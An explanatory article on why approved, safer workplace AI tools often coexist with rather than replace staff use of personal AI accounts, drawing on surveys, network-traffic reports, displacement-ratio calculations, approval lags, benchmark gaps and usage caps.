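# Why approved, safer AI tools often fail to replace the tools people already use

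## Sanctioned tools, shadow AI and displacement

Employers, governments, hospitals and schools increasingly give people an approved AI tool, hoping they will stop using a riskier one. Many people start using the approved tool but keep using the other as well. In a typical case, a company pays for Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside Microsoft's office software, and tells staff to use it for anything internal. An analyst with a Copilot licence has to summarise a forty-page document before a meeting. She pastes it into her personal ChatGPT account, where she has a year of past conversations and knows what sort of answer she will get. She still uses Copilot for other tasks, such as finding an old email.

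The company's usage statistics correctly count her as a Copilot user, but the document has still gone to an account whose contents the company can't see or delete.

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), a study from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reports interviews with managers at 27 Australian operators of energy, water and communications networks. All but one of the organisations reported unapproved AI use. Many had introduced an approved assistant, usually Copilot, and the managers thought it had lowered the risk without fully displacing the public tools. Sometimes the approved tool came too late. One manager said staff were already on ChatGPT when the policies arrived, and "the inertia of that has continued". These are senior people's impressions of what their staff do, so they can show that the two kinds of use coexist but not how much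 use moved from one to the other.

### Shadow IT and shadow AI

Shadow IT is software or hardware that staff use for work without their organisation's approval, though definitions vary slightly. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) limits the term to covert use and calls tools that a department runs openly, in agreement with the IT department, "business-managed IT". *Shadow IT*, 2023 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), applies the term to "unknown assets", meaning those the organisation doesn't know about, and includes a personal cloud account in which someone keeps work files.

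Shadow AI is the same practice with AI tools. It includes using personal accounts on services that the employer has otherwise approved. For example, a worker whose company pays for a business version of ChatGPT is using shadow AI if she puts a work file into the free version without permission. Rowe's *Risks of 'Shadow AI'* reports a security vendor's survey in which about a third of respondents admitted to using free versions of company-approved tools. Shadow AI is often less secret than its name suggests. In another survey, cited in the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, more than half of shadow AI users said that their direct managers knew.

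Sanctioned and shadow AI are harder to tell apart inside approved software. Some of the Australian managers complained that suppliers had switched on unassessed AI features in products their organisations already used. Others worried about what staff could do with an approved assistant, such as working out a colleague's pay from files they were entitled to open. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues treat both as shadow AI. That is a broad reading of the term, but an organisation can indeed approve a tool without having approved, or even imagined, a particular use of it.

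Most shadow AI so far has meant pasting text into a chat window. Canale and Soulis (2026) argue in *Detecting Shadow AI* that AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions on the user's computer in a loop, may be harder for employers to notice. The Australian managers reported no shadow agents, but they may have missed some. In Canale and Soulis's bench tests, a detector they had built for the purpose caught an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three.

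### What research on shadow IT found

Long before chatbots, researchers asked why people work around the systems their employers give them. Klotz and colleagues reviewed 107 publications from 2000 to 2018 and counted how many cited each cause. Forty-one per cent cited shortcomings in the official system, such as rigidity, missing functions or wrong data. The same share cited a poor fit between the IT department and the people it served, where IT staff did not understand the work and users had no training in the central system. Thirty per cent cited employees' drive to perform well or the example of their colleagues, and 21% cited slow IT departments. Only 12% cited a lack of restrictions, and 8% cited a lack of awareness of the rules or the consequences.

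Those percentages measure how often researchers wrote about each cause, which may not match how often it operates. The collection also has far more case studies and interviews than surveys and experiments. Still, the practical guidance is consistent with the percentages. The NCSC considers malice rare and describes staff who cannot share a file with an outside partner, have no approved messaging tool, or have given up on a slow request process.

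If that is the whole story, improving the official system should stop people from using the unofficial one. Klotz and colleagues cite studies that support this, and one that does not. Haag and colleagues compared people who used a shadow system alongside a mandatory one with people who used only the mandatory one. Both groups rated the mandatory system as equally useful, so they concluded that fine-tuning it would probably not stop the shadow use. Comparing ratings is a weaker test than improving a system and watching what people do next, so the conclusion may be too strong. But the finding makes it plausible that people add a second tool for what it offers, without being particularly dissatisfied with the first.

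*Shadow IT*, a later review by Raković, Sakal and colleagues, similarly finds that shadow systems coexist with mandated ones, and that people mostly use them for non-routine problems that the official system has no functions for. A general-purpose chatbot is close to ideal for such problems, which suggests that an approved assistant could take over most of the routine work while people keep using unapproved tools for the rest.

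### Four kinds of sanctioned alternative

A sanctioned alternative is an AI tool that an authority offers or approves in place of one it considers riskier. The most common kind in workplaces is a company licence for a commercial model. The model may be the same one that staff already use at home, but the employer controls the account, can monitor it, and has a contract with the supplier. The concern is data leakage. Illingworth explains in *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* that OpenAI may train its models on what people type into personal ChatGPT accounts unless they switch the setting off, but does not train on business account data by default.

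Illingworth illustrates the harm with the Dutch city of Eindhoven, where council staff uploaded residents' personal data, including youth care documents, to public AI websites in autumn 2025. The council discovered this when it checked a sample of its outgoing traffic. The Dutch broadcaster NOS later put the number at more than 1,000 documents in one month. The council asked OpenAI to delete the files, but by June 2026 OpenAI had not confirmed that it had done so.

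An organisation can go further and build or run its own in-house assistant, often on top of another company's model. This can also keep data inside the organisation. The US Department of Homeland Security configured its chatbot, DHSChat, so that what staff type stays on federal networks, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. An in-house tool can also help the organisation catch errors, because it can connect the assistant to its own documents, log the answers and require a person to review them. Staff may put text from a private chatbot into a report without anyone else knowing that a chatbot wrote it. Keeping a log does not ensure that anyone checks the answers, however. One of the Australian managers expected people to accept an answer because "that's what Copilot or ChatGPT said", and Copilot was usually the approved tool.

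Outside the workplace, health services and schools can offer patients or pupils purpose-built tools. The developers narrow the range of topics, test the answers with clinicians or teachers, and arrange for a human to step in when a user seems to be in danger. They worry mainly about psychological harm, because a general chatbot may go along with a delusion, foster dependence, or respond badly to someone who is thinking of suicide. Employers have much more control over which tools people use than health services and schools do, because they can discipline an employee for using the wrong account. A patient needs nobody's approval to have an app, and a clinic cannot order them to delete it.

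AI companies sometimes release a model only to approved users to prevent misuse. For example, a model that is very good at finding software flaws is useful both to people who fix them and to people who exploit them, so its developer might supply it only to vetted security teams. The approved tool in an office is usually tamer than the alternatives, but a restricted model may be the most dangerous one in existence, and it is made safer by limiting who can use it. The riskier option is a similar model without such checks, such as an open-weight model, whose developer cannot control its use because anyone can download its trained parameters. A security researcher who fails the vetting, or does not want to go through it, may use one of those instead. The policy was never meant to move criminals to the approved model, and has to work on them by denying access.

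### Harm reduction and displacement

Offering people a safer tool is a form of harm reduction, a public health approach that accepts that a behaviour will continue and tries to make it less damaging. The standard example is the needle exchange, which gives sterile syringes to people who inject drugs, without requiring them to stop, because shared syringes spread HIV and hepatitis.

Advice on shadow AI has moved the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that in September 2026 the British agency told organisations to reduce shadow AI but not to expect to eliminate it, and to let staff talk openly about the tools they want. Most of the Australian organisations had reached a similar position. One manager preferred "to monitor, to understand, to educate, and respond" rather than block. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues themselves raise the serious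 objection that when many small breaches pass without visible damage, people come to treat them as normal, and the organisation ends up tolerating a risk that nobody decided to accept.

A sterile syringe protects someone only when it replaces a shared one, so handing out more syringes does not necessarily reduce sharing. Similarly, adoption of a safer AI tool does not guarantee displacement. Adoption means that people use the safer tool, while displacement means that they use the riskier tool less because of it.

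Suppose that 300 people in a company of 1,000 put work documents into personal chatbot accounts. The company launches an approved assistant, and three months later 600 people are using it. That adoption figure doesn't show whether most of the original 300 have switched to the approved assistant, or whether nearly all of the 600 are people who had never used AI at work and the 300 are still using their personal accounts.

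Counting personal accounts before and after the launch would help but not settle the matter, because it would not show what would have happened without the launch. If personal use would otherwise have risen to 450, holding it at 300 is a real effect. If staff were already losing interest, a fall to 200 might have nothing to do with the new tool. The approved assistant could even increase riskier use by teaching people what AI can do and leaving them wanting a better assistant.

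The reduction in risk also depends on which uses move to the approved tool. An employee might shift ninety harmless emails a month to the approved assistant but keep uploading one spreadsheet of customer records to her personal AI account because the assistant handles it badly. This would greatly reduce her use of the personal account while hardly reducing the expected damage.

### Approved, safer and permitted

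All of this assumes that the approved tool is safer. There is usually some reason to think so, but approval does not guarantee it. In February 2025, the information security service for Dutch municipalities (IBD, 2025) reviewed a formal privacy assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The assessment had found a high risk because Microsoft gave users incomplete and incomprehensible results when they asked what data it held about their use of the service. It advised organisations not to use Copilot until Microsoft provided proper access. IBD applied that advice only to the processing of personal data.

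Microsoft later publicised an update in which the Dutch public bodies SLM and SURF advised "responsible adoption", and described an 18-month limit on keeping diagnostic data. According to *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, one municipality's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms (the Algoritmeregister), the supplier does not train models on staff prompts, but the municipality still strongly advises staff against sharing personal data with the tool. Copilot is approved there for some work but is unsuitable for the documents that would do most harm if they leaked.

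Organisations also choose tools for commercial reasons. Copilot is easy to buy for a company that already uses Microsoft's office software, and a company that sells an AI model obviously benefits when its own engineers use it. Cost can also hold back approval. One of the Australian managers said an approved tool "is going to cost money and that's the issue here". These reasons don't make the chosen product unsafe, but when employees are told it is the safe option, that may partly reflect a purchasing decision.

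Organisations sometimes allow personal or public tools. Many of the Australian organisations let staff reach public AI services from work computers. CISA, the US agency responsible for civilian cyber defence, blocked ChatGPT by default but had given its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, a temporary exception, according to Hansen's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception*. Grassley (2026), in a letter from the Senate, cites Politico's report that Gottumukkala had uploaded "sensitive contracting documents" to public ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The agency and Politico disagree about the dates. To the extent that the exception covered the uploads, they were not shadow AI, but they reportedly still set off automated security warnings.

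An employer may also have neither approved a tool nor forbidden it. *员工用AI辅助办公被辞退* ("Employee dismissed for using AI to help with office work"; 胡, 2026), in China Youth Daily, describes such a case from a Beijing court. Ms Wu, a compliance officer at an insurance company, uploaded a summary table of internal audit problems to an outside AI platform in July 2024 for help with slides and data analysis. The company dismissed her a month later for a serious breach of its rules. It had a confidentiality agreement with her and general rules on information security, but no rule against outside AI tools and no training on them. It could not show that the table was a core secret or that any of it had leaked. The court held that the platform's general practice of retaining data was not enough to prove a serious breach, and ordered the company to continue her contract and pay her lost wages. The judge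 advised employers to write down which data staff must keep out of AI platforms.

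## What workplace data show about replacement

An employer can measure whether its approved AI tool is replacing a riskier one by calculating a displacement ratio, which is the fall in riskier use divided by the rise in safer use. Both changes are relative to what would have happened without the approved tool. If 100 more people use the approved tool and 100 fewer people use personal accounts as a result, the ratio is 1. If those 100 people all keep using their personal accounts, or never had any, the ratio is 0. If the approved tool increases the use of personal accounts, the ratio is negative.

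### A worked example from network traffic

The most useful public data on replacement come from Netskope, which sells software for monitoring and controlling employees' web traffic. Its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* draws on anonymised traffic from its customers between October 2024 and October 2025. Over that year, the share of generative AI users who used personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share who used accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. The share who used both rose from 4% to 9%. The number of people using generative AI services in the average organisation tripled over the same period.

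The number of people using personal accounts can rise even as their share of AI users falls. If 78 of 100 AI users have personal accounts, and a year later 47% of 300 users do, the number has nearly doubled, from 78 to 141.

To get a ratio, we also need to assume what would have happened without the new managed accounts. The simplest assumption is that the shares would have stayed constant while the number of users tripled, which would have put 234 people on personal accounts and 75 on managed ones. The actual numbers were 141 and 186, so 93 fewer people used personal accounts and 111 more used managed ones than under that assumption. Dividing 93 by 111 gives 0.84, which means that for every six additional people on managed accounts, about five fewer people used personal accounts.

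This is an illustration rather than an estimate because the result depends almost entirely on the assumption. With constant shares, the tripling cancels out, leaving only the changes in the two percentages. Almost every AI user has a managed or personal account, so when the managed share rises, the personal share must fall by nearly as much unless many more people use both.

A hypothetical company has 100 AI users, divided according to Netskope's initial shares, and gives managed accounts to 200 people who would never have used AI otherwise. Nobody else changes their habits. The share on personal accounts drops from 78% to 26% only because there are more users. The constant-share calculation gives a ratio of about 1, but the true ratio is 0.

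Other assumptions give very different answers for the same observed outcome of 141 personal and 186 managed users:

| What would have happened without the new managed accounts | Personal users | Managed users | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares stay constant while total users triple | 234 | 75 | 0.84 |
| Personal users triple, managed users stay at 25 | 234 | 25 | 0.58 |
| Personal users double, managed users stay at 25 | 156 | 25 | 0.09 |
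| Neither number changes | 78 | 25 | −0.39 |

The last row is hard to believe, given how fast people were taking up AI in 2025 with or without their employers' help. Some displacement seems likely, but the traffic figures are compatible with a ratio of 0.1 as well as one of 0.8.

The shares and the tripling are averages across organisations, so multiplying them gives a result for a hypothetical typical employer. The employers that handed out managed accounts may not be the ones where personal use was growing. Netskope also reports that 90% of organisations were blocking at least some AI apps, so blocking may explain part of the fall in the personal share.

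Netskope's European report covers a slightly later year, from March 2025 to March 2026. The share of AI users on personal accounts fell from 79% to 43%, the share on managed accounts rose from 28% to 72%, and the share on both rose from 7% to 15%. The constant-share ratio is 0.82, close to the global one. The report also gives the share of all users who actively use AI, which rose from 35% to 65%. This makes it possible to count the people using each type of account.

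European employers moved most of their AI users onto managed accounts in a year, but the number of people with a personal account hardly changed. Per 100 people, about 28 used personal accounts at the start (79% of 35 AI users) and about 28 at the end (43% of 65). Those with only a personal account fell from about 25 to 18, while those with both kinds rose from two or three to about ten. If managed accounts absorbed growth that would otherwise have gone to personal ones, that is a real benefit, but it depends entirely on an assumption about how much personal use would have grown without them.

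The European level of AI use is surprisingly high compared with the global report, in which only 15% of people in the average organisation used AI apps each month. Netskope probably counted users differently in the two reports, so it is safer to compare the European figures with each other than with the global ones.

These figures all count people, but the damage depends on what people upload. In the global data, prompts to AI services rose from 3,000 to 18,000 a month per organisation. Incidents in which someone sent sensitive data to an AI app against company policy doubled to an average of 223 a month, although the number per prompt fell. Netskope thinks the true increase in incidents was larger, because half of the organisations had no enforceable data protection policy for AI apps and would have missed many cases.

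### Counting conversations and minutes

Some people use AI far more than others, so a count of users can give a misleading picture of where the work goes. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) instead counts conversations, using data from LayerX, a security company Akamai recently acquired. Forty-seven per cent of workplace AI conversations took place under a personal identity. Netskope's 47% is a share of users, so the match is a coincidence. The average user had 36 conversations, while the top 5% had at least 144 each. A few heavy users in each company could therefore change the overall figure substantially, and an employer that persuaded only its occasional users to switch would see little change in it.

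The other 53% of conversations took place under a corporate identity. In about one in seven of these, the worker had signed in with a work email address but was on a personal or free plan. That leaves roughly 45% of all conversations under both a corporate identity and a business licence.

The split also varies by product. More than 90% of conversations in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini Enterprise took place under corporate identities, while more than 60% of those in ChatGPT and the consumer version of Copilot took place under personal ones. This is partly because hardly any individuals buy Gemini Enterprise for their own use. But it also fits a pattern in which people use the company's product as the company intended and use ChatGPT through personal accounts.

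*Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports figures from another security vendor, Harmonic Security, which analysed nearly two million minutes of AI sessions. It found that employees use personal accounts for work "64.5% of the time". This could mean the share of personal-account time spent on work or the share of work time spent on personal accounts. Only the second would measure how much of the work has stayed outside the company's accounts.

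Harmonic also found that 45.6% of personal activity took place on plans that employers paid for, so people use company accounts for personal tasks as well as personal accounts for work. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a language model sorted the conversations into personal, business and ambiguous, and some of its judgements must have been debatable. Still, Harmonic's conclusion that people do the same kinds of task on whichever tool is open is plausible. It would mean that people often use both kinds of account without deliberately choosing between them.

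### What employees report

Surveys can detect AI use that network monitoring misses. In early 2026, the research and advisory firm Gartner surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries (Gartner, 2026). Of those with access to their employer's AI tools, 88% also used personal AI tools for business tasks. People who used both were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as those who used only their employer's tools.

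Gartner surveyed people only once and relied on their own estimates of time saved, so the 1.7 figure can't show how much adding a personal tool helps. People who are keen on AI, or good at it, are more likely to try several tools and would probably save more time with any one of them. Some jobs also involve more of the writing and analysis that AI speeds up. And people who break the rules to use a tool have a reason to believe it was worth it. Separating these explanations would require giving personal tools to some workers and not others, or at least following the same people as they start or stop using one.

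The 88% figure also can't show that the company's tool failed to replace the others, because an employee who has moved nineteen out of twenty tasks to it counts as a dual user, just like one who has moved none.

Netskope's traffic data give a far lower figure for a similar measure. Of the AI users it tracked, 62% had a managed account and 9% had both a managed and a personal one, so about 15% of managed-account users also used a personal account. In Europe it was 21%. Gartner asked all respondents with access to a company tool what they used, whereas Netskope can count only traffic that passes through its software, which would normally exclude an employee's own phone. One manager in Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues' Australian interviews said, "Everybody has Gemini on their phone". Both figures could be accurate, in which case most dual use happens where the employer can't see it. But Gartner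 probably also counted people who use a personal tool very rarely.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey on the subject, covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with samples designed to represent each country's population. According to the full report, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), 70% of employees who use AI at work used free public tools, 42% used tools that their employer provided, and 18% paid for public tools themselves.

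The figures add up to 130% because respondents could choose more than one answer. Between 12% and 42% of these employees must therefore have used both a free public tool and an employer's tool, which is 29% to 100% of those who used an employer's tool. That range includes Gartner's 88% but not Netskope's 15%.

Not all of the 70% were using shadow AI. Only two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and 6% said their organisation had banned it. Someone who openly uses free ChatGPT at a company with no rules about it hasn't necessarily evaded anything.

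Almost half of the employees who used AI had put company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, into a public tool at least once. Such behaviour was most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67%) or had a policy guiding its use (56%), and least common where there was no policy (33%). Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may be ineffective. That may be right, but employers are also more likely to write a rule after catching people uploading company information, and some of this behaviour consists of breaking policies, which is possible only where a policy exists.

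*The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA at MIT, is often quoted for its finding that 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to a language model, while employees at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work (summarised in Lichtenberg, 2025, *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming*). The NANDA team interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed about 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, which is a small base for a statement about companies in general.

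The comparison is also less striking than it sounds because the percentages are of companies, not workers. A firm of 10,000 counts toward the 90% if just one employee regularly uses a personal ChatGPT account. If the two percentages describe the same companies, at least three-quarters of those with a subscription also had staff using personal tools, which confirms that the two coexist. A buyer would also want to know whether personal use was lower in companies that had paid for an alternative, but the percentages don't show this.

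### Why the estimates differ so much

Published estimates of shadow AI run from about a fifth of workers to nearly nine in ten. At the low end, Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees in which between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's control. Besides Gartner's high estimate, Fast Company (2025) cites a Microsoft finding that 78% of AI users at larger companies bring their own tools to work. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned AI tools.

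Wording explains part of the spread in survey results. Some surveys ask about bringing your own tool, which a manager may have approved, while others ask about secretly using a banned one. Secret use of banned tools is the narrower behaviour and should be less common, but the figure for it is at least twice Lenovo's figure for use outside IT's control. The people sampled or the preceding questions must therefore matter too. The frequency threshold can also change a result considerably. In the Melbourne and KPMG data, 48% of employees who use AI had at some time uploaded company information to a public tool, but only 34% did so "sometimes" or more often.

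The surveys also report shares of different groups. Gartner's 88% is a share of people with access to a company tool, Microsoft's 78% of AI users, and Lenovo's range of all employees surveyed. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* describes an IBM-sponsored survey in which 80% of American office workers used AI and only 22% relied exclusively on their employer's tools. If the 22% is a share of all office workers, then 58% of office workers used other tools at least some of the time. If it is a share of AI users, then 62% of office workers did, which could also be reported as 78% of AI users.

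The surveys sampled different groups, which affects their results. Lenovo surveyed full-time staff of large organisations. The Melbourne and KPMG study included many emerging economies, where 72% of employees used AI at work at least every few months, compared with 49% in advanced economies. Age also matters, since 35% of workers aged 18 to 24 in IBM's survey said they were likely to use only personal AI apps, compared with 14% of everyone else.

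Many respondents also don't know whether they are using shadow AI. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 56% had used AI tools at work without knowing whether it was allowed, and almost one in five didn't know if their employer had a policy. Although the survey was anonymous, Gillespie and colleagues warn that people may have under-reported inappropriate use to look good.

Many of the sponsors benefit commercially if the problem looks large. Netskope, Akamai and Harmonic sell ways to detect or control shadow AI, Microsoft and IBM sell AI tools to employers, and Gartner sells advice on all of these. This doesn't mean that anyone invented numbers, and not every result fits the sponsor's interest. Lenovo also sells to corporate IT departments but published one of the lowest estimates, and Netskope reported that the personal share was falling. Sponsors' interests probably have more effect on which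 question is asked and which answer goes in the headline, so it is worth checking the denominator before quoting a percentage.

### What happens when an employer provides a tool

Records from the tools themselves don't rely on users to remember and honestly report what they did. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to large organisations. OpenAI employees and paid contractors carried out the research. Total output, measured in tokens (fragments of text), grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. New customers account for part of that growth, but output also grew about fourfold among organisations that had adopted the product by June 2025.

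Use of an approved tool can keep growing long after it arrives. The fourfold rise in output does not necessarily mean four times as many users, though, since a few people may be doing much more or the model may be writing longer answers. Use also spread across many kinds of job and task, and early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. Together with IBM's finding about young workers, this suggests that the people most attached to personal AI apps may also be among the heaviest users of the company's apps.

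Microsoft's experience with Copilot was less impressive, although the experiment took place earlier. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received a Copilot licence, and using it was optional. More than 90% of them tried it at least once. In the first week 55% used it, but by the last two months weekly use had settled at about 37%. The average worker with a licence used Copilot in 41% of the weeks.

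An employer could accurately report "over 90% adoption" on this basis even though most of its licence holders did not use the product in a typical week. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, covered 56 of the firms and found a similar weekly average of 38%.

Workers used Copilot in about 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm predicted her use about twice as well as how much she had previously emailed, met and written documents. Dillon and colleagues couldn't observe the reasons, but training and management are obvious candidates. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study of 25,000 workers (abstract in the University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace*) also found that employers' investments in chatbots increased their adoption.

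People used Copilot most in Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, where it can summarise a discussion from the transcript, and next most in Outlook, where it can search and summarise email. Of the three programs that Dillon and colleagues examined closely, Word saw the least Copilot use, partly because not everyone in the study wrote documents regularly. Drafting text in Word competes most directly with using a chatbot in a browser tab, whereas a meeting summary may replace only someone's notes. If much of the use of an approved assistant is for tasks like meeting summaries, adoption can rise a long way without reducing the use of personal accounts.

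Neither study measured use of outside tools. Chatterji and colleagues state that their data exclude personal accounts, and Dillon and colleagues note that workers both with and without Copilot may have been using other AI tools, such as ChatGPT. This was a missed opportunity, especially in the Copilot experiment, which assigned licences at random. The workers without a licence showed what would have happened otherwise, a comparison that Netskope's figures lack. Counting visits to ChatGPT in both groups would have been enough to calculate a displacement ratio without assuming anything about growth.

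### The missing before-and-after study

No published study appears to measure personal-account use in the same workplaces before and after an approved tool arrives. Netskope's data cover two points in time, but those points don't correspond to a tool's launch at any particular employer. The Australian interviews come closest, but they don't include measurements of the change, and several managers were describing plans or expectations. One said that "by giving people a common tool, they'll use shadow AI less", and another organisation intended to block public tools once staff had a corporate version.

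Some employers already hold the records needed to study replacement. One of the Australian organisations had logs of "a huge volume of documents being uploaded into ChatGPT", and another's data protection software had raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. An employer could introduce its approved tool to a few departments at a time, in random order, and compare uploads to personal accounts in departments with and without it. The logs would miss what people do on their phones, so the employer would also need an anonymous survey. OpenAI could study the question on a larger scale because it runs both the personal and the enterprise accounts, but linking employees' private accounts to their employers' accounts would raise serious privacy problems.

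## How approved tools fall behind

People who have an approved AI tool but still use another one often find that the approved tool does less. Its model may be older or cheaper than the one the public gets. The tool may also lack features, be designed for only one task, or have filters that block requests.

### Waiting for security review

Organisations with sensitive data usually check a new model, and the servers it runs on, before they let staff use it. This creates an approval lag, the time between a model's public release and its arrival in the approved tool.

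OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Microsoft (2025) began adding it to the commercial version of Copilot the same day. US government bodies use separate versions that meet stricter security rules. In December, Jones (2025) announced one of these, the GCC-High version, and expected GPT-5 to follow in the first half of 2026. If Microsoft kept to that schedule, GCC-High users got GPT-5 about five to eleven months after commercial customers.

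New models have taken longer to reach the most secret systems. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), Microsoft took 18 months to bring GPT-4 to its top-secret government cloud, which is not connected to the internet.

Some recent delays are much shorter. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the Pentagon's internal AI platform in April 2026, "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers, according to a Google executive. Users had already had a preview version for several weeks. In January, the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, had set an even shorter target, asking for the latest models "within 30 days of public release" and making this a main criterion for buying them. *Anthropic models coming to Microsoft 365 Copilot Government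 Community Cloud*, a post on the personal blog kurtsh (2026), passed on news that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was coming to Microsoft's basic government service only a week after its release. Lags of several months no longer look unavoidable, although the Claude model had only been announced for that service, not delivered.

### Calculating the approval lag

A delay matters more when models improve faster. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on 41 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one scale. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI puts the rate for models without this ability at 6 points a year. An 18-month delay therefore puts a tool about 21 points behind at the faster rate, compared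 with 9 at the slower one.

Suppose an organisation updates its tool every *r* weeks, and each time installs a model that was the best available when it came out *d* weeks earlier. The tool is *d* weeks behind just after an update and *d* + *r* weeks behind just before the next one. On average it is *d* + *r*/2 weeks behind, so the average gap in points is

14 × (*d* + *r*/2) / 52.

When the tool is updated every 26 weeks with models that are already eight weeks old, it is 21 weeks behind on average, or about 5.7 points. The gap grows from 2.2 points just after each update to 9.2 points just before the next.

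| Age of the model when installed | Time between updates | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 2.8 |
| 8 weeks | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| 4 weeks | 26 weeks | 4.6 |
| 8 weeks | 26 weeks | 5.7 |
| 8 weeks | 52 weeks | 9.2 |

In the 5.7-point case, the update schedule accounts for 13 of the 21 weeks and the security review for eight. Updating every quarter would close more of the gap than halving the review time. An organisation that reviews tools quickly can still fall well behind if it updates them only twice a year.

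The formula assumes smooth progress, although the best score jumps whenever a company releases a better model. Its estimate for GPT-5, which scored 150, is still reasonable. The best score was about 155 at the start of 2026 and 162 at the end of June, so government Copilot users would have been between 5 and 12 points behind on the day they got GPT-5, depending on the date. The formula gives about 6 to 13.

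The assumption that the organisation installs the best model is less reliable. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, it scored 154.6, already 1.6 points below the best model. Eight weeks later, another OpenAI release widened the gap to 3.9 points. So much of the Pentagon's gap came from the choice of supplier, and a faster review could not have removed that part. The decimals are not precise, since each score has a margin of error of at least two points either way.

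### What a gap in points means for a task

The index measures general capability a bit like an IQ test does. Epoch AI estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* for each benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The scale is arbitrary, so only the differences between models are meaningful. Epoch set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

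Because the curve is flat at both ends, the same difference can matter a great deal on one test and hardly at all on another. Two pairs of models in data from Epoch AI show this well, since the models in each pair are about 5.9 points apart:

- On GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, the weaker model scored 91% and the stronger one 92%.
- On a mock version of AIME, an American maths competition, the weaker model scored 31% and the stronger one 77%.

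Rewording an email is probably more like the school maths test. Someone who uses an approved assistant mainly for that probably wouldn't notice that its model was six months old, but someone who wants it to find the error in a complicated financial model probably would. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, judged by how long the task takes a human expert. If that relationship still holds, a tool 5.7 points behind can handle tasks a little less than half as long.

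The index has limits as a guide to office work. Developers can tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, and a specialised model may be better at its intended task than its overall score suggests. The index also compares models rather than finished products, so its scores don't reflect features an employer has switched off or limits on how much staff may use the tool.

### Budgets and usage caps

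A model can pass security review and still be too expensive to give to everyone. The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’* reports that AI agents, which call a model repeatedly, have tripled companies' AI bills even though the price per token has fallen sharply. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget by April and then limited employees to $1,500 of tokens a month on each tool, according to the Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’*. Walmart capped the use of its in-house agent.

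In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, an executive at an American finance company with about 2,000 staff said that people were using up spending limits of around $100 in three to five working days. The company was working to block the most expensive models in its coding tool. The executive complained that developers chose Anthropic's Opus by default, even though it was only a few per cent more intelligent than the cheaper Sonnet.

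That was a fair description of some versions. On Epoch's index, Opus 4.6 was about 3 points ahead of Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. But Opus 5, released that July, was nearly 6 points ahead of Sonnet 5. Staff restricted to the cheaper model can therefore lose as much capability as staff whose tool is updated only twice a year.

Personal subscriptions can be much better value than company plans. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, used about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, and paid each $100. Both companies subsidise their plans for individuals and no longer offer those plans to companies as large as Uber. An employee who reaches her employer's limit halfway through the month could buy a lot of extra use with her own money.

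Most employees would never reach Uber's limit. Willison calculated that he would have been about $500 a month under it on each tool. Generous caps affect only the heaviest users, but they account for a disproportionate share of workplace AI conversations.

### Features that employers switch off

When an AI assistant searches the web, its queries are based on what the user typed and may contain confidential information. Microsoft's government versions of Copilot therefore have web search off by default. Jones said that this keeps sensitive data inside the secure environment, but that turning search on where appropriate would improve the answers. Until an administrator does so, a civil servant who asks about last week's court ruling will get a better answer from a free chatbot.

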